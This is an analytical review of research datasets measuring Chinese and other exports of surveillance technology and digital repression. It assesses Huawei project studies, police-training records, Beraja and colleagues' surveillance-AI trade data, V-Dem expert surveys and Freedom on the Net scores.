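All these counts record only sales or installations. The political scientists Carter and Carter (2025) asked whether governments that received Huawei's technology later became more repressive online.

AidData, a research project that tracks Chinese development finance, lists 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, worth about $1.6 billion in total. Communications projects, which include telecoms and surveillance equipment, make up 90 percent of the value. The largest item is a $300 million credit to Indonesia's state telephone company, while the median project was worth $1.2 million. The records also include Kampala's 20 cameras. Few of these projects can have involved much AI, since Chin and Lin date facial recognition and crowd analysis in such surveillance systems to the mid-2010s. Because AidData tracks finance,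 it may well miss equipment that governments bought with their own money.

Huawei's projects went mainly to countries with large populations, low incomes and existing Chinese aid. Once Carter and Carter accounted for such factors, autocracies were no more likely than democracies to receive a project. Economists who recorded sales of facial recognition, however, found that these went disproportionately to autocracies. The split in the raw sums for Huawei's projects depends heavily on Indonesia. Democracies received about 55 percent of the money, but when Indonesia is excluded, autocracies received nearly 70 percent.

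Because recipients differ from other countries in these ways, comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. Carter and Carter instead estimated what would have happened in each recipient country without Huawei. For an autocracy that received a $5 million project in 2010, the method first identifies trends in repression among countries that had received no such project. It then measures how closely the autocracy followed each trend before 2010, using at least five years of data. Continuing the trends past 2010 gives an estimate of how repressive the government would have become anyway. The difference between this estimate and the government's actual score is the effect of the project. The calculation also allows for protests, coups, elections, national income and access to electricity.

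They applied this analysis to four outcomes: website filtering, internet shutdowns, social media monitoring, and arrests for online posts. They repeated it for five minimum project sizes, from $250,000 to $10 million, and analyzed autocracies and democracies separately.

All four outcomes got worse in autocracies. Filtering, shutdowns and social media monitoring rose by 20 to 25 percent of the average gap between autocracies and democracies, and arrests rose by about 10 percent of that gap. On the filtering scale, the average autocracy scores 0.94 and the average democracy −1.28, so filtering rose by roughly half a point. The effects took a year or two to appear. After ten years, the effect on shutdowns had grown to about 35 percent of the gap.

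Carter and Carter found no consistent effect in democracies. The estimates were around 3 percent of the gap, and some pointed towards less repression. Democracies with weak courts, media and civil society were a partial exception, with signs of more shutdowns and monitoring. In Zambia, the security forces of the elected president, Edward Lungu, used Huawei's technology to intercept journalists' encrypted messages and track down the journalists.

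The main weakness is that the outcomes are scores from V-Dem's country experts, so any errors in their judgement carry over into the results. In particular, an expert who knows that Huawei built a country's network may assume that the government spies through it. Carter and Carter tested for this by replacing Huawei's projects with Chinese aid, weapons and other finance. They found no effect, which suggests that the experts were not marking countries down for any Chinese presence. This is a good test, but it does not rule out a reaction to Huawei itself, which has featured in stories about spying in a way that Chinese-built roads have not. The results also held with Freedom House's scores, though these depend on analysts' judgement as well.

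Timing is another problem, because a government that has decided to tighten its control may order equipment and start blocking websites in the same year. Its earlier record would not reveal that decision, so the method would attribute the whole increase in blocking to Huawei. Carter and Carter checked whether the general growth of internet and telephone access had similar effects and found that it did not. This suggests that Huawei's projects are distinctive, but the difference could equally lie in the governments that seek them.

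Secrecy, by contrast, probably lowers the estimates. Some countries in the comparison group will have had Huawei projects that nobody recorded, which makes the known recipients stand out less, so Carter and Carter regard their results as minimums. There is fairly good evidence here that autocracies with Huawei projects became more repressive online than similar countries did, and weaker evidence that the equipment was the cause. There is almost no evidence about AI surveillance itself, because only social media monitoring comes close to it, and governments can do that without machine learning.

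### Police training and police agreements

Two newer datasets from the Carnegie Endowment record China's contacts with foreign police forces. Greitens and colleagues documented 863 training events that Chinese official bodies, mostly police colleges, held for police and security officers from at least 138 countries between 2000 and 2025. The number of events per year rose from 14 in 2010 to 138 in 2019, then dropped sharply during the pandemic.

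Very little of this training concerned surveillance technology. Courses on surveillance and "safe city construction" fall in a category of 65 events, under 8 percent of the total, and the largest part of that category is security for large events. Some border control courses also taught facial recognition. General courses for police officers were much more common, and more than 80 dealt with drug crime. The 138 countries include Australia and several in Western Europe, most of which had sent one or two officers to China for a year to learn the language.

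Greitens and colleagues also left out training by Huawei and other companies, though they hope to add it later. Their scope is reasonable for a study of the Chinese state, but it omits the courses most closely tied to deployment, in which these companies teach police to run the platforms they have just installed.

Unlike the counts of platforms, the police-training dataset can be compared with totals published by Chinese officials. Two authors at a Chinese police university wrote that China had trained more than 15,000 foreign officers by February 2017. The dataset records 4,118 by that date, or 27 percent of 15,000. Assuming average attendance at events with no headcount raises the count to about 8,173, or 54 percent. The official totals may be inflated, so these percentages do not reliably show what share of trained officers the dataset captures. Some of the shortfall may also be due to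 deliberate secrecy. In 2022, an instructor at the Xinjiang Police College warned that foreign critics could exploit sensitive course material and suggested confidentiality rules for the courses.

In *China's Police and Security Cooperation Agreements*, Zhuang, Greitens and Waltz (2026) found 205 agreements that China's Ministry of Public Security signed with 74 countries and Taiwan between 2006 and 2025. For 2008 to 2018, their dataset has 122 agreements, while the ministry's yearly figures add up to 126. Chinese sources, using a broader definition that includes agreements between whole governments, claimed over 400 agreements with 110 countries by 2023.

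Of the 170 agreements with a single partner, 69 mention transnational crime, 61 drugs and 57 terrorism. Zhuang and colleagues did not code surveillance technology as a topic, although some of the 52 agreements on building up police forces provide for trade in equipment. The United States is one of China's five most frequent partners, largely because of agreements on drugs and immigration. Belgium, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have also signed agreements. Signing an agreement does not imply that a country has a Chinese platform.

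Training and agreements are observable proxies that may accompany the purchase and use of surveillance systems. There is good reason to expect a connection, since officers on Chinese courses often visit local police stations to see the latest technology, and speakers from ZTE have taught at seminars in Shenzhen on safe cities for developing countries. But neither dataset records whether a government bought a system or switched it on.

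A proxy can fall while the cooperation it is meant to measure grows. Russia signed fewer police agreements with China after 2015. Zhuang and colleagues suggest one reason may be that a more senior Chinese official took over the relationship, in which case the number of documents fell as cooperation grew closer. They also think European democracies probably have to set out police cooperation in formal documents, while other governments may not bother. To test whether the proxies help locate AI surveillance, a researcher could compare their dates with those of known safe city contracts. If courses and agreements regularly came a year or two before a contract, they would at least suggest where to look next.

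## A worldwide dataset of surveillance AI sales built from company announcements

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (April 2025 version), by Beraja, Kao and two other economists, records 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from suppliers in 36 countries to buyers in 136. Because the dataset includes suppliers from outside China, it can address whether Chinese companies sell to autocracies more than their competitors do, which counts limited to Chinese suppliers cannot show.

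The dataset gives a year for each deal, which the AIGS Index does not, and a country can appear many times. It covers only trade between countries, however, so it leaves out cameras that a police force buys from a company in its own country.

### From 1,300 citations to 1,636 deals

The economists began with the bibliography of Feldstein's 2019 index, which has 1,300 citations covering 75 countries. They used a program to download the text of each source and Google Translate for those in foreign languages. Language software then extracted the exporting country, the importing country, the supplier, the year and whether the deal concerned a smart city. At least one research assistant checked whether each source described an actual sale of AI, and only 313 of the 1,300 did.

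The other 987 sources were not necessarily mistakes in the Carnegie index. Feldstein was looking for governments that use AI surveillance, and a source can be good evidence of that without describing any trade. An article about Chinese police using software from Megvii, a Chinese company, is one example. Most of the academic papers and policy reports he collected describe no trade either. Some of the 987 probably were errors, since IPVM found case studies of ordinary cameras in the same library. But Beraja and colleagues do not break down their reasons for rejecting sources, so an error rate can't be calculated from their figures.

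They then searched the website of every company in Feldstein's report, and news about each one, and processed the results in the same way. They also worked through a list of 2,878 surveillance AI companies from the financial database Capital IQ, because the companies in a report on surveillance states might be unrepresentative.

| Stage | Material | Deals so far | Exporting countries | Importing countries |
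|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie bibliography | 1,300 citations | 313 | not given | not given |
| Companies in the Carnegie report | 15,351 further sources | 1,377 | 36 | 132 |
| Companies in Capital IQ | List of 2,878 companies | 1,636 | 36 | 136 |

The long list of extra companies added only 259 deals and four importing countries. This may be because the earlier search already found most of the market, or because smaller companies seldom announce their foreign sales. Either way, 84 percent of the deals come from the stages built on Feldstein's report, so IPVM's complaint that his list of suppliers reflected publicity applies here too.

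China is the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Together they account for 28 percent of the total, so a count of Chinese sales alone would miss most of the deals that companies announce. Among deals labelled "smart city", China leads with 158 and Germany comes second with 124.

### How many deals did the search miss?

To test the software, the economists read all 206 sources about Google that the software had rejected. Two of them described an AI sale, so about 1 percent of these rejections were wrong.

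That is reassuring about one step of the process, but calculating a detection rate would also require the number of Google deals that the software found, which the paper does not give. Missing two deals would mean a miss rate of 2 percent if the software found 98 others, but 50 percent if it found only two others.

The 15,351 sources yielded 1,064 new deals, so roughly 14,000 yielded none. If the 1 percent error rate for Google is typical, about 140 of those describe a deal that the software missed, although some of these deals may appear in other sources. Because the sample contained only two errors, the true figure could be from under 20 to nearly 500. Google may also not be typical, since it is an American company that journalists cover heavily in English. A Russian or Chinese supplier whose announcements had to be machine-translated would be a harder test.

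The larger problem is that the check covers only documents the search had already found, so the 206 could not include a contract that neither the company nor a newspaper mentioned.

### What counts as a surveillance deal

Beraja and colleagues write that human verification ensures there are no false positives. That claim is too strong, because a research assistant can confirm that an announcement describes a sale but often cannot tell what the product does from the announcement alone.

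The paper's own examples show how hard it is to identify AI surveillance sales from company announcements. One is a case study by Huawei, the seller, about a safe city in Laos. Another is titled "Bosch equips Hong Kong-Zhuhai-Macao Bridge with customized security solutions", and such a contract might include facial recognition or consist mainly of alarms and ordinary cameras. A third is about an Israeli company helping Brazil's federal police seize drug smugglers' assets, and its title doesn't mention faces or cameras.

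Beraja and colleagues called the same 1,636 deals "facial recognition AI" in the December 2022 version and "surveillance AI" in the current one. The newer name is safer because it does not imply that every system recognises faces, but it leaves the category less clearly defined.

Many of the buyers are private. The economists include them because private companies often act as government subcontractors, and because local rules may give the state access to their systems. However, the dataset doesn't record whether a government body ever uses a private buyer's system. The economists repeated their main analyses using only smart city deals, where they describe governments as the explicit purchasers, and got broadly similar results. This makes private buyers less of a concern, but the problem of definition remains because "smart city" projects like Phuket's may contain no AI surveillance.

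The number of deals also doesn't measure scale. The economists know the contract value for only about 5 percent of deals, roughly 80. Among these, the median is $22.5 million for Chinese deals and $21.5 million for the rest, which they take as a sign that Chinese and other deals are similar in size. But companies probably prefer to publish the value of their larger contracts, so these medians may not be representative of the other 95 percent.

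### China's export advantage

China exports a lot of almost everything, so 250 deals are not necessarily unusual. The economists therefore asked whether it exports more surveillance AI than its other high-technology trade would suggest.

Customs statistics alone cannot track sales of surveillance AI, because the international classification of traded goods has no code for AI, and a camera that recognises faces may fall under the same code as one that does not. The economists used their own dataset for AI and United Nations customs data for comparison, choosing 16 product codes that they associate with "frontier" technologies such as robotics, drones and genomics.

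They then estimated this equation for every combination of exporter, importer and technology:

trade = β₀ + β₁ × China + β₂ × AI + β₃ × (China × AI) + controls + error

| Term | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| trade | 1 if the exporter sold this technology to the importer, 0 if not | |
| β₀ | The starting level, for exporters other than China and technologies other than AI | not given |
| β₁ | How much more likely China is than other exporters to sell a country a non-AI technology | −0.026 |
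| β₂ | How much more likely other exporters are to sell a country AI than another frontier technology | −0.356 |
| β₃ | China's extra likelihood of selling AI, beyond what β₁ and β₂ predict | 0.474 |
| controls | The size of both economies and the distance between them; some versions add shared borders, language, law or religion | |
| error | Whatever the other terms do not explain | |

Comparing AI with other technologies removes the effect of general trading habits. If Pakistan buys everything from China, its purchases of Chinese AI add nothing to β₃, which reflects only an excess of AI over other technologies.

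To illustrate the result with invented numbers, suppose China sells a typical frontier product to 90 of every 100 countries and surveillance AI to 55, while a similar exporter sells the frontier product to 90 and AI to 8. China's shortfall in AI is 35 points and the other exporter's is 82, so β₃ is 47 points. China would have a clear advantage in AI, even though it sells AI to fewer countries than the typical frontier product.

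Beraja and colleagues misdescribe their estimate when they write that China is 47.4 percentage points more likely to export AI than other frontier technologies. Their later estimates, which use only Chinese exports, show that China was less likely to sell AI than another frontier technology, by about 60 points when the buyer was a mature democracy and about 38 points when it was any other country.

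The size of the estimate is also hard to interpret. In the equation as printed, β₂ and β₃ add up to China's own gap between AI and other technologies, which would be 12 points in favour of AI. This does not fit gaps of 38 and 60 points in the other direction, so the published estimates probably come from a model with terms missing from the equation.

China's rank is more certain than the exact number. It had the largest advantage of any exporter, more than ten points ahead of the United States. It sold to 83 countries, compared with 57 for the United States. When the economists compared China with the United States alone, China's advantage was 17 points.

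A remaining weakness is that the comparison uses two different kinds of records. Customs officers record most shipments whether or not anyone publicises them, while an AI deal enters the data only if someone announces it. An exporter whose companies publicise their surveillance work will therefore seem to specialise in AI. The comparison products also cover a very broad range, including steam turbines and radioactive materials.

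### Which governments buy

The economists divided importing countries by Polity score, which runs from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic). Countries that score 7 or higher count as mature democracies, and the rest form one group, "autocracies and weak democracies".

According to the paper's abstract, autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI. In the raw data they import much less, averaging 8.5 deals per country compared with 18.2 for mature democracies. Much of that difference reflects wealth, which the regression adjusts for. After the adjustment, they are 3.8 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to buy another frontier technology from a given exporter, but only 0.5 points less likely to buy surveillance AI. On these estimates, the two groups are about equally likely to buy surveillance AI, and autocracies and weak democracies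 stand out only because they buy less of the other frontier technologies.

Relative to its pattern for other frontier exports, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, with a plausible range of about 2 to 42 points. The difference for American exports was close to zero. Chinese aid did not explain the pattern. The economists also tested 167 other characteristics of importing countries. Only three, all largely measures of a country's size, had a larger positive association with Chinese AI sales: energy production, the size of the labour force and the number of votes cast.

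In the 2022 version, 45 percent of China's deals were with autocracies and weak democracies, compared with 23 percent of American deals. China's sales therefore leaned more toward these countries, but more than half of its deals were still with mature democracies. Greitens, who counted platforms instead of deals, found that the level of democracy made little difference to adoption.

Beraja and colleagues add that AI is the only frontier technology that China exports disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies. But their test could hardly have found such a pattern for the other technologies, because it records only whether China sold a country any of the product, and China appears to sell these broad product groups to nearly every country. They also ran the test on trade volume, and the pattern for AI remained. That version is also flawed, because it compares the number of announced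 AI deals with the value of customs shipments.

The tilt is less certain in smaller samples. When only the deals from Feldstein's report are counted, it falls to 17 points, with a plausible range of −3 to 36. The paper presents deals made up to 2017 as a separate check, but the China figures for those deals match the ones for Feldstein's deals to the last digit. Two different sets of deals are unlikely to give identical figures, so one set of results may be a copying mistake. Until the economists explain the match, the two should count as one check.

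### Purchases in years of unrest

For the third finding, the economists tested whether autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years when they had more unrest than usual. Their equation gives each country its own baseline, so constant turbulence in a country does not by itself affect the result. It also removes changes that affect all countries in the same year, such as a worldwide boom in AI sales.

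A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest was associated with a 7-percentage-point increase in the likelihood of a Chinese deal in the same year. The increase was 9 to 10 points when the economists also accounted for each country's own trend, total trade and GDP, though the plausible range for these larger estimates begins just above zero. Purchases did not rise before the unrest, and mature democracies showed no similar pattern.

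The paper's abstract describes the imports as "following domestic unrest", but the data are yearly, so a contract signed in February would be matched with a protest in October of the same year. The estimate for the year after unrest is slightly negative. Large contracts can also take a long time to negotiate, so some governments must have begun talks before the protests that supposedly prompted them.

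It is also unclear whether the pattern is specific to China. The estimates for American exports range from 11 to 24 points, but they are too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a very large one. Beraja and colleagues interpret this as an absence of demand for American AI during unrest, but the data are too thin to tell.

Countries that bought more Chinese AI in years of unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, a one-standard-deviation increase in such purchases went with a fall of 0.56 on an index covering fair elections, media bias, violence and monitoring. The economists suggest that governments tightening their control take several measures at once, and they do not claim that the equipment caused the decline. They found a similar rise in imports of Chinese arms during unrest. Only one of the 21 countries with above-median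 purchases later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 below the median. This difference is suggestive, but a few different outcomes would remove it. For smart city deals alone, the association with declining elections was much weaker and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### Measuring unrest from the news

The third finding depends on the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone (GDELT), which uses software to sort events in news reports from around the world into 20 types. Beraja and colleagues count 12 of these types as unrest, which gives them 18.4 million events. The 12 include protests, assaults and mass violence, but also demands, disapproval, investigations and sanctions. Beraja and colleagues do not mention filtering events by who was involved, so a foreign government's criticism of a trade policy might count as domestic unrest.

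GDELT is large because nobody checks its entries by hand. It contains more than 400 times as many events as ACLED, a manually coded database, according to *CEHA* (2024), a paper on conflict data for the Horn of Africa. *Growing Pains for Global Monitoring of Societal Events* (Wang, Kennedy and colleagues, 2016) examined how well automated systems like GDELT work. Only 21 percent of GDELT's protest events referred to real protests, according to a summary from Northeastern University, where one of the researchers teaches.

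Duplicates are another problem. *Forecasting Change in Conflict Fatalities with Dynamic Elastic Net* (2022) reports that the same event can appear in GDELT several times, and the researchers had to remove the repeats themselves. Beraja and colleagues, by contrast, state that GDELT records an event once even if several outlets cover it. *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories* extracted protests in six European countries from GDELT and needed extra data, machine translation and human coding to make the results usable.

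If these errors were random, they would mostly make the link between unrest and purchases look weaker than it is. Errors that follow press attention are more worrying. In the raw data, mature democracies average about 6,700 recorded unrest events, compared with 5,300 in other countries, and the gap probably reflects heavier press coverage more than greater unrest.

Giving each country its own baseline removes lasting differences in news coverage but not changes from year to year. When foreign journalists cover a country more, GDELT will record more events there, and a search of company news may well find more surveillance deals. Recorded unrest and purchases would then rise together even if the government had bought nothing extra. The economists' comparison with other frontier technologies cannot rule this out, because those figures come from customs records, which do not depend on journalists.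 A better test would use hand-coded protest data and the date of each contract, preferably to the month.

### Sales that companies keep quiet

American companies might hide their sales to autocracies to avoid criticism, which would make China's sales look more skewed toward autocracies by comparison. Beraja and colleagues show that companies do announce such sales, citing press releases about an American deal in Kuwait and a Chinese one in Saudi Arabia. They also point out that comparisons within China's own exports do not depend on what American companies disclose. When they removed the United States from the data, China's export advantage rose slightly, from 47 to 49 points.

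The last answer, which leaves out American sales, is good evidence that unannounced American sales do not account for China's overall advantage. It cannot show whether the United States really sells less to autocracies than China does, and it does not correct for any similar silence by German, Israeli or Japanese companies. Two press releases show that companies sometimes announce awkward sales, but not how often.

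Comparisons within China's exports could also be biased. A Chinese supplier may publicise a project in a friendly autocracy but keep quiet about one in a European city, where an announcement might provoke a campaign against it. The data would then exaggerate how far China's exports tilt towards autocracies.

Three of the 23 American companies in the dataset have published restrictions on their sales, which is different from not announcing them. IBM restricts sales by type of regime, Microsoft restricts those to police departments, and Google restricts those to all governments. The first restriction came in 2018. American exports in the data from before then already tilted towards mature democracies by about 23 points, so the restrictions do not seem to explain the difference between American and Chinese exports.

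### An unfinished paper and a dissenting thesis

In May 2026, the website of one of the economists, Kao, still listed the study as a working paper that the *American Economic Review* had invited them to resubmit. Some of its figures are inconsistent. The text reports 238 deals between China and the hundred largest economies, but the averages in the summary table imply about 190. The text also limits the analysis to those hundred countries, but the number of observations in the main regression exactly matches 150 exporters, each paired with 149 importers. These discrepancies don't overturn the findings, but anyone reusing the dataset should check which version they have.

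No independent team appears to have rebuilt the dataset or repeated the analysis. The nearest thing to a challenge is a University of Chicago thesis, *Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), which argues that researchers have overstated China's export of digital repression. It describes the buyers as ideologically diverse, with mostly practical motives. It also finds only limited evidence that Chinese surveillance products reduce unrest, and suggests they may even increase protest in the short term.

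The range of buyers is consistent with Beraja and colleagues' data, in which mature democracies also buy a great deal from China. The disagreement is mainly about motives, which can't be determined from a list of sales. The thesis also relies on GDELT for protest data, so it shares that weakness, and its customs data have no code that separates surveillance AI from other electronics.

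## Expert surveys and composite scores of digital repression

Press searches and sales records reveal only what someone has published. A survey of country specialists might reveal more, because a lawyer who defends arrested bloggers may know what the police read even if no newspaper has reported it. Four academics run such a survey, the Digital Society Project, using the staff and methods of V-Dem, the democracy-rating project from which Feldstein took his list of countries. The current version, *Digital Society Project Dataset v8* (Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues, 2026), covers 179 countries from 2000 to 2025.

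*V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 5,000 specialists, called country experts or coders, have contributed to V-Dem over the years. V-Dem recruits coders for a country from a list of 100 to 200 candidates. Most coders are academics, and most are citizens or residents of the country they rate. Only the project managers in Gothenburg, Sweden, know who takes part, which protects coders who live under the governments they are rating. V-Dem aims for at least five coders for every question.

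V-Dem first invited coders from its surveys on the media, civil society and the courts to take part in the digital survey, and then recruited specialists on the internet and politics. Many of these coders may therefore know more about press law than about surveillance software. The first edition of the data ended in 2018, so answers for the early years depend on memory and hindsight.

### How answers become scores

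Each coder works alone and chooses from a set of ordered answers, usually numbered 0 to 4. V-Dem combines these numbers into a country score using a statistical model, which Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) set out in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*. Marquardt and Pemstein argue that a simple average can be inaccurate, because experts differ in how much they know and in how they interpret the scale.

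The model treats an answer as the result of two steps. First, the coder forms an impression of the country:

impression = true level + the coder's error

The coder then compares this impression with their own cut-off points between answers. For example, the coder answers 2 if the impression falls between the cut-off separating 1 from 2 and the one separating 2 from 3.

Suppose two coders, Ana and Ben, are judging how thoroughly a government monitors social media, where 0 means that it watches nearly everything and 4 that it watches nothing. Both know that the interior ministry has software that reads posts about elections and strikes and ignores most other subjects. They form the same impression, which is −0.2 on the model's underlying scale, but their cut-offs differ:

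| Coder | Cut-off between 0 and 1 | Between 1 and 2 | Between 2 and 3 | Between 3 and 4 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2, "somewhat comprehensive" |
| Ben | −1.5 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1, "mostly comprehensive" |

Suppose two experts, Ana and Ben, rate how comprehensive a country's surveillance is when its software tracks elections and strikes but ignores most other subjects. Ana gives it a 2 because she thinks software with such gaps is only somewhat comprehensive. Ben gives it a 1 because he thinks elections and strikes are the subjects that matter. Neither has made a mistake. Their average is 1.5, but it would rise to 2 if someone with Ana's standards replaced Ben, even if nothing in the country changed.

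Most V-Dem coders rate only one country, and from those ratings alone nobody could tell whether a low score reflects a strict coder or a repressive government. V-Dem therefore also has coders rate short descriptions of invented countries, called anchoring vignettes, and some coders rate additional real countries. If one coder gives lower answers than another for the same invented countries, V-Dem's statistical model attributes the disagreement to the first coder's cut-offs between answer categories.

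The model also estimates how large each coder's errors usually are. The probability that a coder gives answer k is:

P(answer = k) = F((upper cut-off − true level) / σ) − F((lower cut-off − true level) / σ)

Here σ is the typical size of the coder's errors, and F gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. If the true level is −0.2, Ana will answer 2 about 46 percent of the time when her σ is 1, and about 70 percent when it is 0.5. Coders with a smaller σ have more influence on the final score.

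Since there is no answer key, the model has to estimate a coder's reliability from agreement with the other coders. This could give misleading results when the subject is secret. If four coders share a false impression and the fifth has spoken to someone inside the ministry, the model will rate the fifth as less reliable.

### How certain the scores are

The model produces a score for each country and year, typically between −5 and 5, with zero close to the average for the whole dataset. V-Dem also converts the scores back to the original answer scale. It reports every score with an interval that contains 68 percent of the probability, so the true level lies outside it about one time in three, even if all the model's assumptions hold.

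V-Dem tells users they can be confident that a difference between two scores is not a result of measurement error if the scores' intervals do not overlap. This is too strong for 68 percent intervals, because about 16 percent of the time, two countries with the same true level and equally large, independent errors would still have intervals that do not overlap.

The model assumes at least five coders per score, but V-Dem can't always find that many, especially for countries with small populations. The *Digital Society Survey Codebook* (Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues, 2026) strongly advises against using any score based on three or fewer coders. With so few, one coder's change of mind can move the score more than real changes in the country do. The dataset gives the number of coders for each score, so users can remove scores with too few, though this may also remove countries that other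 sources barely cover.

V-Dem's scores shift slightly between editions as coders join and leave, so a trend should come from a single edition. The software also lets coders apply one answer to many years at once. A coder who treats 2010 to 2020 as a single period has made one judgement rather than eleven, so the score can't be used to identify the year a ministry bought its monitoring software.

### The question on social media monitoring

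Only one question in the survey deals directly with how much governments watch people. In the March 2026 codebook, it begins "How comprehensive is the surveillance of political content in social media" and specifies surveillance by "the government or its agents". Coders choose one of five answers:

| Answer | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Extremely comprehensive" | The government watches virtually everything on social media |
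| 1 | "Mostly comprehensive" | It watches most content and covers most key political issues thoroughly |
| 2 | "Somewhat comprehensive" | It does not watch everything, but covers key political issues about half the time |
| 3 | "Limited" | It watches political content only to a limited extent |
| 4 | "Not at all, or almost not at all" | It does not watch political content, apart from a few exceptions |

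A coder choosing between 1 and 2 has to know what proportion of posts an agency reads, which few people outside the agency can know. The choice is also harder because the definition of social media includes private messaging services such as WhatsApp and Signal as well as public platforms. If a government read every public post but no encrypted messages, two well-informed coders could reasonably score it differently.

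The question covers only actual monitoring, so a government that has bought monitoring software but never used it should get a 4. The survey has separate questions about whether a government *could* block websites or shut down the internet, but none about whether it could monitor social media.

The question also does not distinguish software from people, and the survey does not ask about cameras, facial recognition or smart policing. A government that uses facial recognition at every junction but does not monitor social media would get a 4, while one that employs thousands of clerks to read political posts by hand could get a 0. The Carnegie index would include only the first.

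Even for social media surveillance, it is hard to check one source against the other. Feldstein's 2022 index lists 38 countries with at least one documented system of this kind. To get a comparable number from the survey, a researcher would have to set an arbitrary threshold for how comprehensive monitoring must be to count.

### The Digital Repression Index

Feldstein compiles a second index, which readers could confuse with his count of AI surveillance. It draws entirely on the Digital Society Project and does not record which technologies each country uses. The latest version, Feldstein's *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (2026), covers 2004 to 2024.

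It combines the scores from eight survey questions:

- website filtering
- internet shutdowns
- social media shutdowns
- censorship of social media posts
- false information spread by the government at home
- false information spread by political parties at home
- arrests for political posts
- social media monitoring

Feldstein combines the variables by factor analysis, a method that infers a hidden quantity from variables that rise and fall together. If governments that block websites also tend to cut off the internet and arrest bloggers, the method attributes this pattern to a common factor, here called digital repression. It then estimates each country's level of that factor, giving the most weight to the variables most strongly correlated with it.

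Factor analysis is a sensible way to summarise overlapping scores, but it makes the index a poor guide to surveillance. Only one of the eight variables measures monitoring, and factor analysis sets aside any variation in it that the other variables don't share. A government that unblocked websites and quietly started monitoring their readers could therefore appear less repressive.

The common factor may also reflect the coders' general opinion of a government. A coder who considers a government brutal may score it harshly on all eight questions, including those the coder knows little about. The scores will then correlate for a reason unrelated to what the government does online, and factor analysis can't separate this effect from real repression.

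Feldstein calculates a second score, for the capacity to repress, from four more questions. They cover the technical ability to filter websites and shut down the internet, skill in cyber security, and resources for regulating online content. None covers the ability to monitor people, so a country can acquire a new surveillance system without raising its capacity score.

The first version, Feldstein's *2019 Digital Repression Index* (2020), adjusted three of the variables, including monitoring, for how widely people use social media. Feldstein lists no such adjustment among the steps for the 2026 version. Anyone comparing 2019 with 2024 should therefore take both years from the newer file.

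### Freedom on the Net

*Freedom on the Net*, Freedom House's annual report on internet freedom, scores countries using researchers' judgement, without a statistical model. The *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology* lists 21 questions, whose points add up to a total from 0 to 100. Obstacles to access account for 25 points, limits on content for 35 and violations of users' rights for 40. A country with 70 or more points is "Free", one with 40 to 69 is "Partly Free", and one below 40 is "Not Free".

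Three of the questions bear on surveillance. They cover restrictions on anonymity and encryption (4 points), state surveillance of internet activities (6 points), and companies' collection of user data (6 points). For state surveillance, researchers consider nine sub-questions, one of which is whether the authorities use AI to watch people online "without appropriate oversight". The sub-questions carry no points, so there is no separate score for AI surveillance. A government that used AI under strict judicial control might lose no points, and street cameras are outside the survey's scope.

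State surveillance can change a country's total by at most six points, and even serious cases may not change it at all. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the main essay of the latest edition, reports that US federal agencies extensively surveilled online activists who opposed immigration raids in Minnesota, yet the US total stayed at 73. The total had already fallen by three points the year before because of restrictions that have continued, so the unchanged score means that conditions remained bad.

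Budget cuts have made the scores harder to compare over time. Through 2024, at least one outside researcher or organisation per country drafted the scores and a full report, then defended the scores at a regional meeting. In 2025, Freedom House's own staff scored the countries and consulted independent experts on most of them. A change in a country's score between the 2024 and 2025 editions could partly reflect the change of scorers.

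Coverage has also shrunk, from 72 countries in the 2025 edition to 38 in the 2026 edition, which was published in October and covers June 2025 to May 2026. According to Freedom House, the 72 countries had 89 percent of the world's internet users. Freedom House paused work on 34 of them and chose the remaining 38 to represent a range of regions, political systems and types of internet control.

Conditions worsened in 16 of the 38 countries and improved in eight. Vesteinsson describes this as the 16th consecutive year of global decline, but a hand-picked group of 38 countries is weaker evidence about the world than the earlier group of 72. Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure*, report that 9.1 percent of internet users live in countries rated "Free". That figure presumably excludes people in free countries that Freedom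 House did not assess this year. If so, it is not comparable with figures from earlier editions.

### What agreement between experts proves

The Digital Society Project's researchers have tested their data against Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net* in two ways. In one test, they matched each of Freedom House's questions with the closest question in their own survey and added up the answers using Freedom House's weights. For 2009 to 2020, the resulting totals had a correlation of 0.876 with Freedom House's own scores, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

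The largest gap was for Tunisia in 2011, which scored about 20 in *Freedom on the Net* and 75 in the rebuilt version. The survey's coders accounted for the January revolution, while Freedom House's score did not reflect it until the following edition. This suggests that some disagreements result only from timing.

In the second test, a research assistant who knew neither the survey data nor the countries answered the survey's questions using only Freedom House's reports. Of 18,852 answers, 33 percent matched the survey's scores exactly and another 41 percent were one point away. The researchers consider both figures encouraging. Two people choosing at random on a five-point scale would match exactly 20 percent of the time and be within one point 52 percent of the time, so the combined 74 percent is clearly better than guessing but less impressive than it sounds.

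The mismatches were concentrated in poorer countries. Of the 34 countries with the worst match, all but three were in the Global South, while nearly all members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, were among the best matches. The researchers suggest that their coders, who mostly live in or come from the countries they rate, know things that Freedom House does not. Another possibility is that less information exists about these countries, so both sources may be wrong more often. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

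Neither test provides much evidence about the monitoring question in particular. A correlation between total scores depends heavily on easy cases such as Estonia, which both sources put near the top, and China and Iran, which both put near the bottom. The researchers also checked the survey against published studies of China, for which the survey's coders had chosen the most extreme answer on government social media monitoring in 2020. The match is reassuring, but almost any informed person would have given the same answer.

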